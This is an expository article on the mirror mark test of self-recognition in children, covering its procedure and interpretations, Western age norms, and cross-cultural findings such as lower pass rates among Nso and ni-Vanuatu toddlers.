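# Cultural and age differences in children's mirror mark test results

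## How the mirror mark test works and what it is meant to show

The mirror mark test, or rouge test, checks whether a child or an animal recognises its own reflection. An adult secretly puts a spot of colour on a part of the child's face that the child can see only in a mirror, then brings her to the mirror and watches. She passes if she touches or removes the spot on her own face while looking at the reflection. Psychologists take a pass as a sign of mirror self-recognition, knowing that the body in the mirror is one's own. Most children in Western samples pass by 24 months. Far fewer do in several rural communities outside the West, and in one of them this holds up to the age of six. Researchers disagree about why. Some think that these children recognise themselves but hold back from touching the mark; others think that this form of self-awareness develops later where upbringing stresses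 it less. Much of the disagreement is about what a child has to do, besides recognising herself, to pass.

### The procedure

Long before the mark test, Dietrich Tiedemann in 1787 and Charles Darwin in 1877 both concluded that children recognise themselves in a mirror by about the age of two. As Meltzoff points out, neither worried much about which behaviour should count as evidence. The mark supplies a fixed criterion. The psychologist Gordon Gallup published a mark experiment with chimpanzees in 1970, and another psychologist, Beulah Amsterdam, published one with infants in 1972. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mirror self-recognition* (2017), Amsterdam developed her version without knowing of Gallup's.

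In *Self-Recognition in Primates*, a 1977 review, Gallup describes how he kept young wild-born chimpanzees one at a time in a small cage facing a full-length mirror for ten days. At first they bobbed, vocalised and threatened, as they would on meeting a strange chimpanzee. After two or three days they began to use the mirror to groom parts of the body they could not otherwise see, pick food from between their teeth and make faces. Gallup took this as recognition but worried that his impressions would not persuade others, so he added the mark. He anaesthetised each animal, removed the mirror, and painted a red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. He had first tried the dye on his own skin to check that it had no feel or smell. Once the animals recovered, he counted how often they touched the marked places without a mirror. When he brought the mirror back, the count rose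 more than 25-fold. Other chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror were marked and tested the same way and never touched the marks, so the first group had presumably learned to recognise themselves during the ten days.

Gallup based his prediction on what he would do himself. He told the magazine Nautilus that it seemed "pretty obvious" that he would reach up to inspect marks on his face if he saw them in a mirror.

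With children everything goes faster, and distraction takes the place of the anaesthetic. Kristen-Antonow, Sodian and colleagues (2015), in *A longitudinal study of the emerging self*, tested 24-month-olds in Munich in a way that is typical:

1. **Familiarisation.** The experimenter plays with the child in front of the mirror until the child has looked at it at least three times, once for two seconds or more.
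2. **Marking.** Away from the mirror, the parent wipes the child's nose with a cloth that carries hidden traces of lipstick, and so leaves a mark on the nose or cheek.
3. **Check.** The experimenter watches whether the child reaches for her face, which would suggest that she felt something. In this study no child did.
4. **Exposure.** The experimenter draws the child's attention back to the mirror, for instance by moving a puppet in front of it, until the child has again looked three times.
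5. **Scoring.** Observers go through the video and record whether the child touched the mark.

The procedure and scoring vary between laboratories. Filippetti and Tsakiris (2018), in *Just Before I Recognize Myself*, waited about five minutes between marking the infants and showing them the mirror, which gave the infants more time to show whether they had felt the paint. They also counted infants as recognising themselves if they stared at the mark and looked shy or ashamed, even if they did not touch it. Asendorpf, Warkentin and Baudonniere (1996), in *Self-Awareness and Other-Awareness II*, accepted a touch to the matching spot on the wrong side of the face, an easy mistake to make with a mirror.

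Bard, Todd and colleagues write in *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants* that the animal and child versions of the test have developed separate methods and assumptions since the 1970s. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito, in *The Mirror Test*, call Amsterdam's child version less rigorous. A chimpanzee passes by touching the marked places more often with the mirror than without it, whereas a child can pass with a single touch. Instead of counting the child's touches without a mirror, the experimenter only observes that she left her face alone beforehand.

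### What a child has to do to pass

Behind that single touch lie at least six conditions. The child must

- see the mark in the mirror;
- link the image to her own body;
- know that the mark does not belong there;
- find the spot on her face by hand;
- want to touch it;
- think that touching it is allowed.

Linking the image to one's own body is self-recognition in the strict sense. Knowing that the mark does not belong also depends partly on self-recognition, because the child needs some idea of how they normally look. The other conditions concern eyesight and attention, motor skill, motivation, and the child's understanding of the social situation. Experimenters can reduce problems with eyesight and attention by making the mark large and requiring the child to look in the mirror a number of times.

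A child's idea of her own appearance is surprisingly easy to disturb. In a 2006 experiment that Kristen-Antonow and colleagues discuss, Nielsen, Suddendorf and Slaughter changed what 24-month-olds were wearing on their legs, so that they saw unexpected trousers in the mirror. Children who had not seen the change did badly on the test, but seeing the new trousers for 30 seconds was enough to correct this. People take an interest in a mark only if it clashes with what they expect to see, so a child with no particular expectation of a clean face might recognize herself, see the mark, and find nothing odd about it.

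Touching the mark is a separate skill from recognising oneself, since the child cannot see her cheek directly and has to guide her hand using a reversed image. Medical Xpress (2024) reports on an experiment in which researchers used small vibrating discs to prompt infants to touch their faces. The infants who touched their faces more recognised themselves about two months earlier than children typically do. This practice may have helped them recognise their faces, or it may have helped them reach the mark once they recognised themselves. The test cannot easily distinguish between these explanations because children must touch the mark to pass.

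Asendorpf, Warkentin and Baudonniere tested directly whether children's motivation to touch the mark affects the result. They gave one group of 18-month-olds the classic test. In a second group, the experimenter first asked each child to help wipe a spot of rouge off a doll's face. If the child later ignored the mark on her own face, the experimenter offered a tissue and asked for help to clean "the face", without pointing at the child or the mirror. In both groups, 45 per cent touched the mark without being offered a tissue, and a further 16 per cent of the second group did so after the offer. The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the researchers tested one group after the other instead of assigning children at random. Asendorpf and colleagues argue that if the children who responded after the offer had merely copied the doll routine without understanding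 the reflection, they would have wiped the mirror, which was the simplest thing to do. Some children seem to need a reason to care about a mark on the face.

A toddler whose mother has just wiped her nose and who is now standing in front of a strange adult may well wonder whether she is allowed to touch the mark, a question that hardly arises for a chimpanzee waking up in its cage. This matters most for results from outside the West. In *Cultural Variations in Children's Mirror Self-Recognition*, Broesch, Callaghan and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the test to 82 Kenyan children between 18 and 72 months old, and far fewer of them touched the mark than Western findings would suggest. Researchers disagree about whether doubts about what adults allow contributed to this result.

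### What a pass is said to show

Gallup's own interpretation of the test is the most ambitious. He and his co-authors define self-awareness at its most basic as the ability to become the object of one's own attention, and they argue that nobody could work out whose reflection it is without already having a sense of self. They also argue that a creature aware of its own mind can use its experience as a model for the minds of others, so species that fail the test should also lack intentional deception, sympathy and empathy. As support, they point out that embarrassment, personal pronouns and autobiographical memory appear in children only after they recognise themselves. However, this is a correlation in time, and much else changes in the second year of life.

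Michael Lewis and Jeanne Brooks-Gunn, whose 1979 work became the model for many later studies of children, also connect passing the test with having a self-concept, though their account focuses more on the face. As Filippetti and Tsakiris summarise it, the child notices that the reflection has certain features and moves when she moves, and understands that these features and movements represent her.

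In *Mirror Self Recognition and Self-Identification*, the philosopher Alexandria Boyle objects that Gallup reads too much into a pass. A mirror shows a body, and nothing in the task singles out any mental property of the subject, so passing cannot show that the subject thinks of itself as a mind that persists through time.

The psychologist Robert Mitchell proposes a more modest account, kinaesthetic-visual matching, which does not require the child to reflect on herself. From the feeling of her own movements, she forms a rough moving outline of her body. She compares it with the reflection and finds that the two look alike and move together. Since she also knows that mirrors give accurate images, she infers that the reflection is of her own body. The trouser experiment suggests that this account is incomplete, because the children seem to have compared their reflection with their memory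 of how they looked as well as with the movements they felt.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes offers the most minimal interpretation of the test. Heyes (1995), in *Self-recognition in primates*, prefers the term "mirror-guided body inspection" and denies that this behavior would imply a self-concept. Heyes (1996), in *Self-recognition in primates*, maintains that it requires the use of "novel, displaced visual feedback to guide action". Someone could use the information in a mirror to guide a hand to her cheek without thinking about why the information is there. The only thing she would need to know about herself is that her body is distinct from the rest of the world.

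Boyle thinks that the accounts of Mitchell and Heyes both leave something out, and she cites evidence from monkeys. Japanese macaques have learned to reach for food with a hand they could see only in a mirror, yet they still failed tests of self-recognition. They could use displaced visual feedback and presumably knew something of what their bodies looked like, but on Boyle's view they lacked the thought "that's me". That thought requires objective self-awareness, the ability to think of oneself as an object with properties that others can observe. Feeling angry does not require it, because the feeling leaves no doubt about who is angry. But someone who notices a furious face in a live video of a crowd, and then realises that it is her own, has identified herself with something she saw from the outside, and she could have been wrong about who it was. A child who recognises herself in a mirror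 for the first time makes the same sort of identification. Many authors accept that mirror self-recognition is a sign of objective self-awareness, even where they disagree about how much else comes with it.

The developmental psychologist Philippe Rochat (2003) suggests that children's unease in front of mirrors may come from a gap between how they represent themselves from within and how others see them. He compares this with the anthropologist Edmund Carpenter's report that adults of the Biami, an isolated people in Papua New Guinea who had presumably never used mirrors, reacted with terror and anguish when they first saw themselves clearly. If passing the test expresses concern about how one looks to others, a child who recognises herself but lacks that concern could fail.

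### Why a failure is harder to read than a pass

A false positive is a pass by a subject that lacks the capacity the test is meant to detect. It can come from a lucky guess or from training. Boyle, following Mitchell, gives an example of a lucky guess: an animal mistakes its reflection for a marked stranger and wonders whether it might be marked too. B. F. Skinner and his colleagues showed the effect of training by teaching pigeons to peck at dots on their own bodies, and then to use a mirror to find dots on a wall. According to Nautilus, the birds then used the mirror to locate and peck at dots on their chests, although a bib kept them from seeing the dots directly. Gallup and his co-authors reply that the experimenters had trained the very response that the test measures, which is like teaching people the answers to an IQ test, and that the pigeons never used the mirror to preen. To judge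 a pass, one can check whether the subject had training, whether it also uses mirrors to inspect itself unprompted, and whether it touches marked places more than unmarked ones only when the mirror is there.

A false negative is a failed test by someone who has the capacity being tested. A child who passes has met all six conditions at once, barring a false positive, but a failure shows only that the child missed at least one, not which. Asendorpf, Warkentin and Baudonniere allowed for this uncertainty by scoring about a quarter of the children who took the classic test as "ambiguous", most often because the children studied their reflection closely and then did nothing about the mark. In Heyes's view, no experiment can prove that a capacity is absent, because someone can always say that the conditions were wrong for revealing it. A failure can still leave the hypothesis of self-recognition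 without support.

Researchers can narrow the possible explanations for a failure with a control task, which makes the same demands as the test except for the capacity in question. Studies of apes and monkeys usually add a second mark on the wrist or belly, where the animal can see it without a mirror. Suarez and Gallup used such a control in *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas* (1981) to show that their gorillas were interested in marks and willing to touch them, which made indifference a poor explanation for their failure. Heyes objects that the control doesn't fully match the test, because touching a wrist takes less effort and coordination than touching the head. For children, a wrist mark would also help show whether they feel allowed to remove a mark. A girl who rubs a stranger's paint off her arm evidently feels free to do so, but she might not feel as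 free to touch her face in front of a mirror and an audience.

A control that establishes why one group fails the mark test does not establish why another group fails it. Heyes sees no reason to assume that infants and monkeys fail for the same reason, or that all infants do. Two 18-month-olds from the same town might fail for different reasons, and so might a toddler in Munich and a five-year-old in Kenya.

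## The age at which children in Western samples pass, and what changes it

In Western samples, the first children pass the mark test at about 15 months, and most pass by about 24 months. Anderson (1984), in *The development of self-recognition*, found that the early studies generally agreed on both ages. Between those ages, a child's result can depend on the scoring rule, the kind of image shown and the day of the visit.

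### The early norms

Amsterdam (1972), in *Mirror self-image reactions before age two*, tested 88 children aged 3 to 24 months. The youngest treated the reflection as a playmate. Older infants became wary of it and then embarrassed in front of it, and children recognised themselves late in the second year.

The end of this sequence is better supported than the rest. Infants in their first year smile and babble at the mirror, kiss it and hit it, but Anderson found less agreement on whether they go through a social phase like that of many animals. Three-month-olds already respond differently to their reflection and to a live baby, which would be surprising if they took the reflection for another child. Researchers also dispute the wary phase.

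Embarrassment varies a lot between studies. In her master's thesis at Memorial University of Newfoundland, *The Development of Visual Self-Recognition in Infancy*, Edison counted a child as embarrassed only if she smiled, looked away and moved her hands to her hair, face or clothes. Only 15 of 90 toddlers did all three, notably fewer than Lewis and Brooks-Gunn had led her to expect. Edison suggests that a small room with few people in it put the children at ease. She also cites 1984 research in which autistic children wiped the mark off at once without any show of feeling, so a child can evidently pass without visible concern for how she looks to others.

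Lewis and Brooks-Gunn studied children aged 9 to 24 months, most of whom came to recognise themselves between 15 and 24 months, according to LibreTexts' *Development of Sense of Self*. In 1984 they compared their results with Amsterdam's and those of a 1977 study by Schulman and Kaplowitz. According to Edison's summary of the three studies, no child under 15 months touched the mark, between 5 and 50 per cent did so from 15 to 18 months, and about three quarters did so from 18 to 24 months. *Mirror-image responses and the development of self-recognition during the first two years*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, used Amsterdam's checklist of mirror behaviours with 77 infants. It reports a lower figure for nearly the same ages, with self-recognition in 52 per cent of those aged 19 to 24 months.

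Bennett Bertenthal and Kurt Fischer (1978) thought that most of the disagreement in earlier work came from researchers watching for different behaviours, which appear at different ages. They gave 48 infants aged 6 to 24 months five tasks in front of a mirror, each of which required the infant to coordinate more actions with the image than the one before. Forty-six of the infants fitted the predicted order exactly, passing every task easier than the hardest one they managed. Turning round to find an object seen in the mirror came before touching the mark, and naming oneself came after it. Researchers who count turning round as self-recognition will therefore report an earlier age than those who require the infant to touch the mark, and those who require naming will report a later age.

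Edison's toddlers did not follow the first part of that order. Twenty-four per cent touched the mark but failed to locate a toy that the experimenter had silently lowered over their heads, and 12 per cent located the toy but did not touch the mark. These results suggest that children do not need to be able to locate reflected objects before they can find a mark on their own noses. Anderson had already questioned whether turning towards a reflected object is any evidence of self-recognition. With the toy task left out, 86 per cent of the children fitted a different sequence, in which they first touched the mark, then used words such as "me" and "mine", and then picked out their own photograph from three.

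### Scoring rules and marks

Current studies differ in what they count as a pass. In *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy*, the infant has to touch her face on or near the mark while looking at her reflection. In *Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict*, the experimenter also points at the reflection and asks "Who is that?", and a child who answers with her name or a first-person pronoun passes without having to touch the mark. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* also accepts words, prompted or not. Under the looser rule, children who know whose reflection it is but leave the mark alone can pass. Children who have only learned what to say at a mirror may also pass, since Bard and colleagues suspect that a mother's encouragement draws out well-rehearsed answers.

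Counting staring as a pass makes an even larger difference. Edison watched each child for 90 seconds and, like Asendorpf and colleagues, scored those who only stared at the reflection as "ambiguous". At 18 months, 60 per cent of the children passed by touching, and including the starers raised the figure to 90 per cent. The age group had only ten children, so the difference amounts to three toddlers.

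Edison came to think that many of the starers recognised themselves. Some looked into the mirror and then shyly away. Others seemed surprised at first and then went on looking around, as though they knew something was on their nose and did not mind. Staring is weak evidence of self-recognition, because a baby who thinks she is looking at another baby may also stare at a blue nose. The shy look away is better evidence, though Anderson considered the validity of such self-conscious reactions poorly established.

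The length of the test matters for a similar reason. Edison counted touches in the first 30 seconds as immediate recognition and touches in the following minute as delayed recognition. An experimenter who took the mirror away after 30 seconds would score the slower children as failures.

The mark itself seems to matter less, as long as the child can see it. Edison used blue face paint because red is hard to see on a rosy-cheeked toddler. Bard and colleagues found that applying the mark openly did not improve results, so secrecy apparently does not make the test harder. Secrecy is still useful because a child who knows about the paint could touch it without using the mirror.

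A single touch is enough for a child to pass, so it also matters how often children touch their faces for other reasons. Edison cites Bullock and Lütkenhaus (1990), who showed unmarked infants a mirror and saw none touch their faces spontaneously. Lewis and Brooks-Gunn had seen some infants wipe their own faces after noticing a mark on their mother or another infant, so a touch might be a lucky guess. Johnson (1983) tested this with video and found that children of 18 months or more often reached for the mark when the screen showed their own image, but children of all ages rarely did so when it showed another marked infant. Chance touches therefore probably inflate the Western figures very little.

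### What a single visit hides

Most norms come from cross-sectional studies, in which each child takes the test once and researchers compare children of different ages. *Variability in the early development of visual self-recognition* (Courage, Edison and Howe, 2004) compared a cross-sectional sample with ten toddlers who were tested every two weeks from 15 to 23 months. The cross-sectional sample had 90 white, mostly middle-class children, ten for each month of age, who took the tests in a laboratory. The ten toddlers in the repeated tests took the same tests at home. Edison's thesis describes the work in detail.

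In the cross-sectional sample, the share of children who passed jumped between 16 and 17 months. Edison's thesis treats this as a sudden onset, consistent with Lewis and Brooks-Gunn's view that self-recognition changes dramatically in the second year.

The ten toddlers followed over time first passed at 17.1 months on average, with a range of 15.5 to 21 months, and many then failed at the next visit. Some behaved as though they had never seen the task before. One boy first passed at 15.5 months, stared at himself or looked embarrassed at the visits from 16.5 to 18.5 months, and did not begin to pass reliably until 19 months. On average, the ten children reached three passes in a row at 19.1 months, two months after their first pass. The 2004 article concludes that self-recognition emerges gradually, with wide variation before it becomes stable, and that the cross-sectional data masked this.

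Small groups can make a jump look sharper than it is. If 40 per cent of all children of a certain age would pass on a given day, a random group of ten would contain two or fewer passers about one time in six, and six or more about equally often. Results for two neighbouring months could therefore differ widely even if children had hardly changed between them. The rise from 15 to 23 months is much too large to be chance, but its exact shape is uncertain.

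To explain why a child would pass, fail and pass again, Edison favours the psychologist Robert Siegler's idea that a new skill is fragile at first and that children go back and forth between old and new ways of responding. On that reading, recognition itself comes and goes. Alternatively, the child might recognise herself every time but only sometimes care about the paint. Boredom alone probably doesn't explain the pattern, since it should have produced more failures as the visits went on, whereas the children's performance became steadier. The records fit both unstable recognition and changing interest in the mark, and in either case one failure at 17 or 18 months is weak evidence about a child.

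The repeated visits may have helped the children pass earlier. Edison concluded that practice had this effect, but her statistical comparison is biased towards that conclusion. She compared the average age at which the ten children first passed with the age at which 75 per cent of the cross-sectional sample passed. The average would usually be lower even if practice had no effect. Her graphs do show a higher proportion of the ten passing at each age than of the children tested once, but the ten also had the advantage of being tested at home.

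### Which children pass earlier

The 60 children with high exposure to mirrors at home passed about as often as the 30 with low exposure. Edison measured exposure by asking parents whether the child had mirrored toys, whether she could see herself in mirrors around the house, and how often the family played in front of one. All the children lived where mirrors are common, so the result does not show whether a child who had hardly ever seen one would pass.

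General mental development matters more than age. Edison cites studies of children with Down's syndrome in which only those with a mental age of at least 15 months recognised themselves, whatever their age in years.

Temperament and care also seem to be related to when children pass. Lewis and Ramsay (1997) measured how strongly infants reacted to inoculations at 2, 4, 6 and 18 months, and found that those who had reacted strongly from early on recognised themselves sooner. Lewis, Brooks-Gunn and Jaskir (1985) found that infants who were insecurely attached to their mothers at 12 months passed earlier than securely attached infants. They suggested that a child under stress, with less effective parents, becomes more watchful and therefore aware of herself sooner. Neither family income nor maltreatment affected the age of passing in a 1991 study, and neither did a mother's depression in a 1997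 study. All three were, however, associated with differences in the feelings that children showed at the mirror.

These are correlations within Western samples, and a fussy temperament could produce both the insecure attachment and the early pass. Still, they make it more plausible that a child's upbringing can affect when the child passes, and they are evidence against treating an early pass as a sign of better care or healthier development.

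### Changing the legs

Nielsen, Suddendorf and Slaughter (2006) have gone furthest in separating the steps of the task, by changing one step at a time. Their paper, *Mirror Self-Recognition beyond the Face*, reports three studies with a total of 144 toddlers aged 18 and 24 months. In the first, each child had a sticker on the leg in one condition and on the face in another, and could see either sticker only in the mirror. The toddlers touched the two stickers about equally often.

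This result is evidence against the idea that the mark test measures something specific to faces. A face attracts attention, and a smudge on it may be embarrassing in a way that a sticker on a leg is not. If these concerns decided whether Western toddlers pass, the two pass rates should have differed. *Mirror Self-Recognition in ni-Vanuatu Toddlers*, by Petrović, Schäfer and colleagues, has since used the leg version as a control task in a small-scale society.

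The other two studies used the unfamiliar trousers described earlier. After looking at the trousers for 30 seconds, toddlers touched the stickers on their legs and faces at equivalent rates. A child can learn what she is wearing in that time, but can hardly develop the ability to recognise herself.

So the toddlers most likely already had the capacity, which the trousers hid and the look revealed again. It is less clear how the trousers hid it. The children may have recognised their legs but found nothing odd about the sticker, or they may not have recognised the legs as their own. In either case, the experiment deliberately produced false negatives in Western toddlers using only unfamiliar clothes.

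### Live video in place of a mirror

Replacing the mirror with live video has a longer-lasting effect. *Visual self-recognition in mirrors and live videos* (Suddendorf, Simcock and Nielsen, 2007) reports three experiments with a total of 123 children. In the first, children aged 24, 30 and 36 months saw a live video of themselves, while a control group saw themselves in a mirror. The video image was the same size and orientation as a reflection and moved when the child moved. The children who saw the video still did worse than the control group, and only the 36-month-olds came close to a perfect score.

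The researchers tested whether two-year-olds find video harder because they expect a television to show other people. They put a mirror where a television's screen should be, and most 24-month-olds recognised themselves in it, so the set itself did not cause the difficulty. Video also differs from a mirror because the camera sits in a different place from the image, so a child cannot look herself in the eye. The third experiment removed eye contact by marking and showing only the legs. Video was still harder, but this result is less secure than the first experiment's because the mirror results used for comparison came from earlier research.

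Live video affects the step in which the child links the image to her own body. Suddendorf and colleagues treat the result as another case of the "video deficit", a general tendency of two-year-olds to do worse with video than with the real thing. A missing sense of self is a poor explanation for the failures, because a two-year-old who passes with a mirror and fails with live video has shown that she can recognise herself, though not yet in every kind of image. The experiments show that the age of passing depends on both the child and the medium, but it is harder to say whether video hides a general capacity or the capacity starts out tied to mirrors.

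Adding a delay makes the task harder still. Povinelli, Landau and Perilloux (1996) showed children a video of themselves from three minutes before, and four-year-olds but not two-year-olds reached for the mark. They took success as the beginning of a "proper self", one that extends through time. Suddendorf followed up this work in *Children's Understanding of the Relation Between Delayed Video Representation and Current Reality*, testing 40 children, and found that three- and four-year-olds who failed with the delayed video passed with a mirror. Unlike a mirror image, a delayed image does not move with the child, and she has to infer that the mark she had three minutes ago is still there.

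### Practice with vibrating discs

While Nielsen and Suddendorf changed what the child sees, Lisa Chinn, Jeffrey Lockman and colleagues focused on how the child reaches. *Self Recognition and Tactile Guidance*, their laboratory's page at the University of Texas at Austin, describes how infants get better over the first year at bringing a hand to a light touch on the face, and links this skill to passing the mirror test. In an experiment published in 2024, the researchers tried to speed up this process.

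The University of Texas at Austin's *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch* describes a study that began when the children were about 14 months old, before the usual age of passing. The researchers put small vibrating discs on the children's foreheads and cheeks, and the children reached up to touch them. The researchers then turned the children towards a mirror and watched them reach for the discs again. Next, the children took the standard mark test, which they could pass by touching the mark or by saying their name or a word such as "me". A control group spent time in the same laboratory with the same mirrors, but without the discs. Children in both groups returned every month until they passed or reached 21 months.

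The gain of about two months mentioned earlier comes from comparing frequent face-touchers with the usual age of passing, and these children may have been ahead in other ways. Monthly testing could also have brought their first pass forward, if Edison is right about practice. The control group had monthly tests too, so comparing the two groups gives better evidence of the discs' effect than comparing face-touchers with the norm. Two months is also the gap that Edison found, in the same ten children, between a first pass and three passes in a row.

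Unlike the look at the new trousers, this training lasted long enough for children to develop a new ability. Lockman believes that it helped to create self-awareness, because infants learn about themselves by acting on their own bodies. *Self-recognition* (2024), a commentary on the experiment, stresses that the children touched the discs while watching themselves in the mirror, which would let them connect the feeling of a touch with the sight of it and so strengthen the link between image and body. The practice may instead have improved only their aim. The scoring can help test this, because better aim could not be the reason if trained children also began to name themselves in the mirror earlier.

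The training may also have made children less hesitant to touch their faces in front of a stranger. Month after month, adults had stuck things on their faces, stood them in front of a mirror and let them reach up, so touching one's face in that room was ordinary by the time the paint appeared.

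## Comparisons of toddlers across cultures

If a few months of practice with vibrating discs can help a child pass the test earlier, daily care in the first year and a half might too. Several teams have looked for such an effect by testing toddlers in societies where adults treat babies very differently. Most of the children were between 16 and 22 months old, when many Western toddlers are beginning to pass. Some of these societies also have few mirrors, and researchers studied that difference first.

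### Familiarity with mirrors

Priel and de Schonen (1986) gave the mark test to children from a Bedouin tribe who had no experience of mirrors and to Israeli children who were familiar with them. The two groups passed at about the same age. In *Cultural differences in self-recognition*, Ross, Yilmaz and colleagues call the 1986 study influential and note that other authors often cite it to show that mirror self-recognition is universal.

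Toddlers evidently do not need long experience with mirrors to pass. Edison's Canadian results also suggest this, although all of her children had at least seen mirrors. By contrast, Gallup's chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror never touched their marks. Perhaps toddlers can learn enough about mirrors in the few minutes of play before the marking. Two-year-olds in the trouser experiment needed only 30 seconds to update their idea of how they looked.

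The warm-up may matter most for children who have never seen a mirror, and if the experimenter rushes it, some of them may fail even though they can recognize themselves. The Bedouin result therefore does not guarantee that children elsewhere would pass under a different procedure. Petrović and colleagues recorded how toddlers in Vanuatu engaged with the mirror, in case limited exposure to mirrors made the task harder.

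The Bedouin result also counts against the view that growing up in a traditional community outside the West makes children pass late. The Bedouin children were not behind, even though their lack of mirrors should have delayed them further. How much this result counts against the later findings depends on how Bedouin mothers treated their babies, because the later studies are about parenting.

Heidi Keller, a developmental psychologist at the University of Osnabrück, led much of that later work. Keller (2009), in *Cultures of Infancy. The Foundation of Developmental Pathways*, assumes that earlier experience with mirrors or shiny surfaces makes no difference to the mark test. One of her own interviews gives a reason to check this. A mother in Los Angeles said her three-month-old son had been more interested in the mirror than in playing with her, and that she thought it best to let him look.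 Parents who follow a baby's interests in a home with mirrors will also give the baby more time in front of them, so an apparent effect of parenting may partly be an effect of the mirrors.

### Greek, Costa Rican and Nso toddlers

Keller distinguishes two styles of caring for babies. Distal parenting relies on talk, face-to-face exchange and toys, so it reaches the baby mainly through sight and hearing. Proximal parenting relies on body contact and physical guidance. All societies use both, but in very different amounts. Among the Nso, a farming people in north-western Cameroon, babies spend most of their first weeks wrapped against their mothers' bodies, even while the mothers cook or work in the fields. *Developing patterns of parenting in two cultural communities* (Keller, Borke and colleagues, 2011) reports a Nso saying that the bodies of mother and infant need to be "glued together".

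Keller, Yovsi and colleagues (2004), in *Developmental Consequences of Early Parenting Experiences*, observed mothers with their three-month-old babies and tested the children again at 18 to 20 months. The families were Nso farmers, middle-class Greeks from Athens and middle-class Costa Ricans from San José. The Greek toddlers, whose mothers had used a distal style, were ahead in recognising themselves. The Nso toddlers, whose mothers had used a proximal style, were ahead in self-regulation, which here meant following an adult's instructions. The Costa Rican mothers had mixed the two styles, and their children came in between on both measures. A textbook table from Macmillan, adapted from the study, gives figures for the two groups that differed most:

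| | Nso, Cameroon | Athens, Greece |
|---|---|---|
| Playtime at 3 months in which the mother held the baby | 100% | 31% |
| Playtime at 3 months in which the baby played with objects | 3% | 40% |
| Toddlers' self-recognition | 3% | 68% |
| Toddlers' immediate compliance with a request | 72% | 2% |

The gap in pass rates between Western toddlers (68 per cent) and Nso toddlers (3 per cent) could reflect a delay of only four or five months, because Western pass rates climb so steeply after 15 months. A delay of two years would produce the same figures at this age. So would no delay at all, if the Nso toddlers recognised themselves but left the mark alone.

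Testing older children helps estimate the length of the delay. Petrović and colleagues tested 56 children aged 17 to 36 months in a rural community in Vanuatu that lives by growing its own food. The youngest child to pass was 24 months old, and most children were passing by the end of their third year, roughly nine to twelve months later than Western children. Among toddlers of 18 to 22 months, 68 per cent passed in urban Canada and 7 per cent in rural Vanuatu, a difference about as large as the one Keller found.

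A similar timetable, shifted by most of a year, is consistent with self-recognition developing later in some places. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because children may also become more confident about touching the mark as they get older. It also does not show that the Nso are nine months behind, since Nso and Vanuatu families may have little in common apart from being rural.

### From prompt replies to the mirror

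According to the developmental account, mirror self-recognition develops at different ages across cultures because caregivers treat infants differently. In *Parenting styles and the development of the categorical self*, Keller, Kärtner and colleagues (2005) examined one feature of early care, how promptly a mother responds to what her baby does. They measured this at three months in German middle-class families and Nso farming families, then gave the children the mark test at 18 to 20 months. The German mothers responded promptly more often than the Nso mothers, and the German toddlers recognised themselves more often. Prompt responding statistically accounted for some of the variation in self-recognition.

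In Keller's explanation, a baby in a Western middle-class home spends a lot of time lying on her back while a parent bends over her, looks at her, talks to her and imitates her. The parent usually reacts within a second. According to Keller, a very young baby can remember an event for only about that long, so she couldn't connect a slower reply with what she had done. When she smiles and her father smiles back right away, she experiences herself as the cause of his smile.

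These parents also talk to a baby as though she had plans of her own. One Los Angeles mother asked her three-month-old, "Want to look at mommy for a second or are you busy?" Keller thinks that months of this draw the child's attention to her own wishes and intentions and teach her that she is separate from other people. In the second year this awareness becomes a categorical self, an idea of oneself as a distinct thing with boundaries, and a child who has it can recognise herself in the mirror.

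Nso babies get less of this kind of exchange. Keller, Borke and colleagues filmed 20 German and 30 Nso mothers playing with their babies every week for the first 12 weeks of life. Face-to-face contact increased in the German families but stayed low in the Nso families. The German mothers talked more about what the baby wanted or was doing, and the Nso mothers talked more about other people and what one owes them. These observed differences in care support the early steps of the account.

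The later steps are harder to support. It is unclear why a child who has learned to notice her intentions should recognise her face sooner, since, as Boyle points out, a mirror shows only a body. *The Development of Mirror Self-Recognition in Different Sociocultural Contexts* (Kärtner, Keller and colleagues, 2013) treats a pass as an index of toddlers' sense of themselves and others as "autonomous intentional agents", which presupposes a link between noticing intentions and recognising one's face.

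Imitation could link parenting to self-recognition more directly. A baby whose parents copy her expressions many times a day gets practice at seeing what her own movements look like, and Mitchell thinks that children recognise themselves by matching the movements they feel to those they see. Kristen-Antonow and colleagues mention a related idea, that a baby uses the adult as a screen on which she can see herself as an object. However, Ross and colleagues cite experiments in which infants as young as three months noticed when the movements they saw did not match those they felt. Babies can evidently match movements more than a year before they pass the mark test, so something else must develop before they pass, and distal parenting would have to speed that up too.

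In the West, insecurely attached infants pass the mark test earlier than securely attached ones, which also fits the account badly. Psychologists usually regard prompt, sensitive care as one of the sources of secure attachment, so if such care brought self-recognition forward, securely attached infants should pass earlier. The finding only partly contradicts the account, because a baby's attachment at 12 months is a poor guide to how fast her mother reacted nine months earlier.

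Keller and her colleagues measured the mothers' behaviour long before the mark test, so the toddlers' self-recognition cannot have caused it. But a mother who responds quickly to a three-month-old will probably also do other things differently later, and those could affect when her child passes. German mothers responded more promptly and German toddlers passed more often, so across the whole sample passing is associated with promptness, but also with anything else that the German families had more of, such as picture books. The link between promptness and passing would be more convincing if the children of the more responsive mothers passed earlier among Nso families alone.

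### Toddlers who do as they are told

Keller considers the Nso toddlers' greater compliance as important as their low pass rate. In one compliance task, their mothers asked them several times to fetch an object or put it away. In another, an experimenter showed the child attractive food in a transparent container, told the child not to open it, and left the room for two minutes.

According to the developmental account, each society speeds up the development of the abilities it values. *Children's Self-Regulation in Cultural Contexts* reports that Nso parents expect children to do household duties and look after younger ones from an early age, while the Greek parents mainly encouraged independence. Each group of toddlers was ahead in what its parents valued, which makes it hard to attribute the low Nso pass rate to generally slow development. Fear of the testing situation is also a less likely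 explanation, but it remains possible because the mothers made the requests, and a child may obey her mother while being wary of the visitors.

The same finding also fits the rival compliance account, according to which children who fail the test recognise themselves but do not touch the mark because they are unsure what adults allow. Toddlers who have learned to act on instructions may wait for one, and nobody gives one in the mark test. Nso upbringing could therefore produce both the 72 per cent and the 3 per cent in the table without delaying self-recognition.

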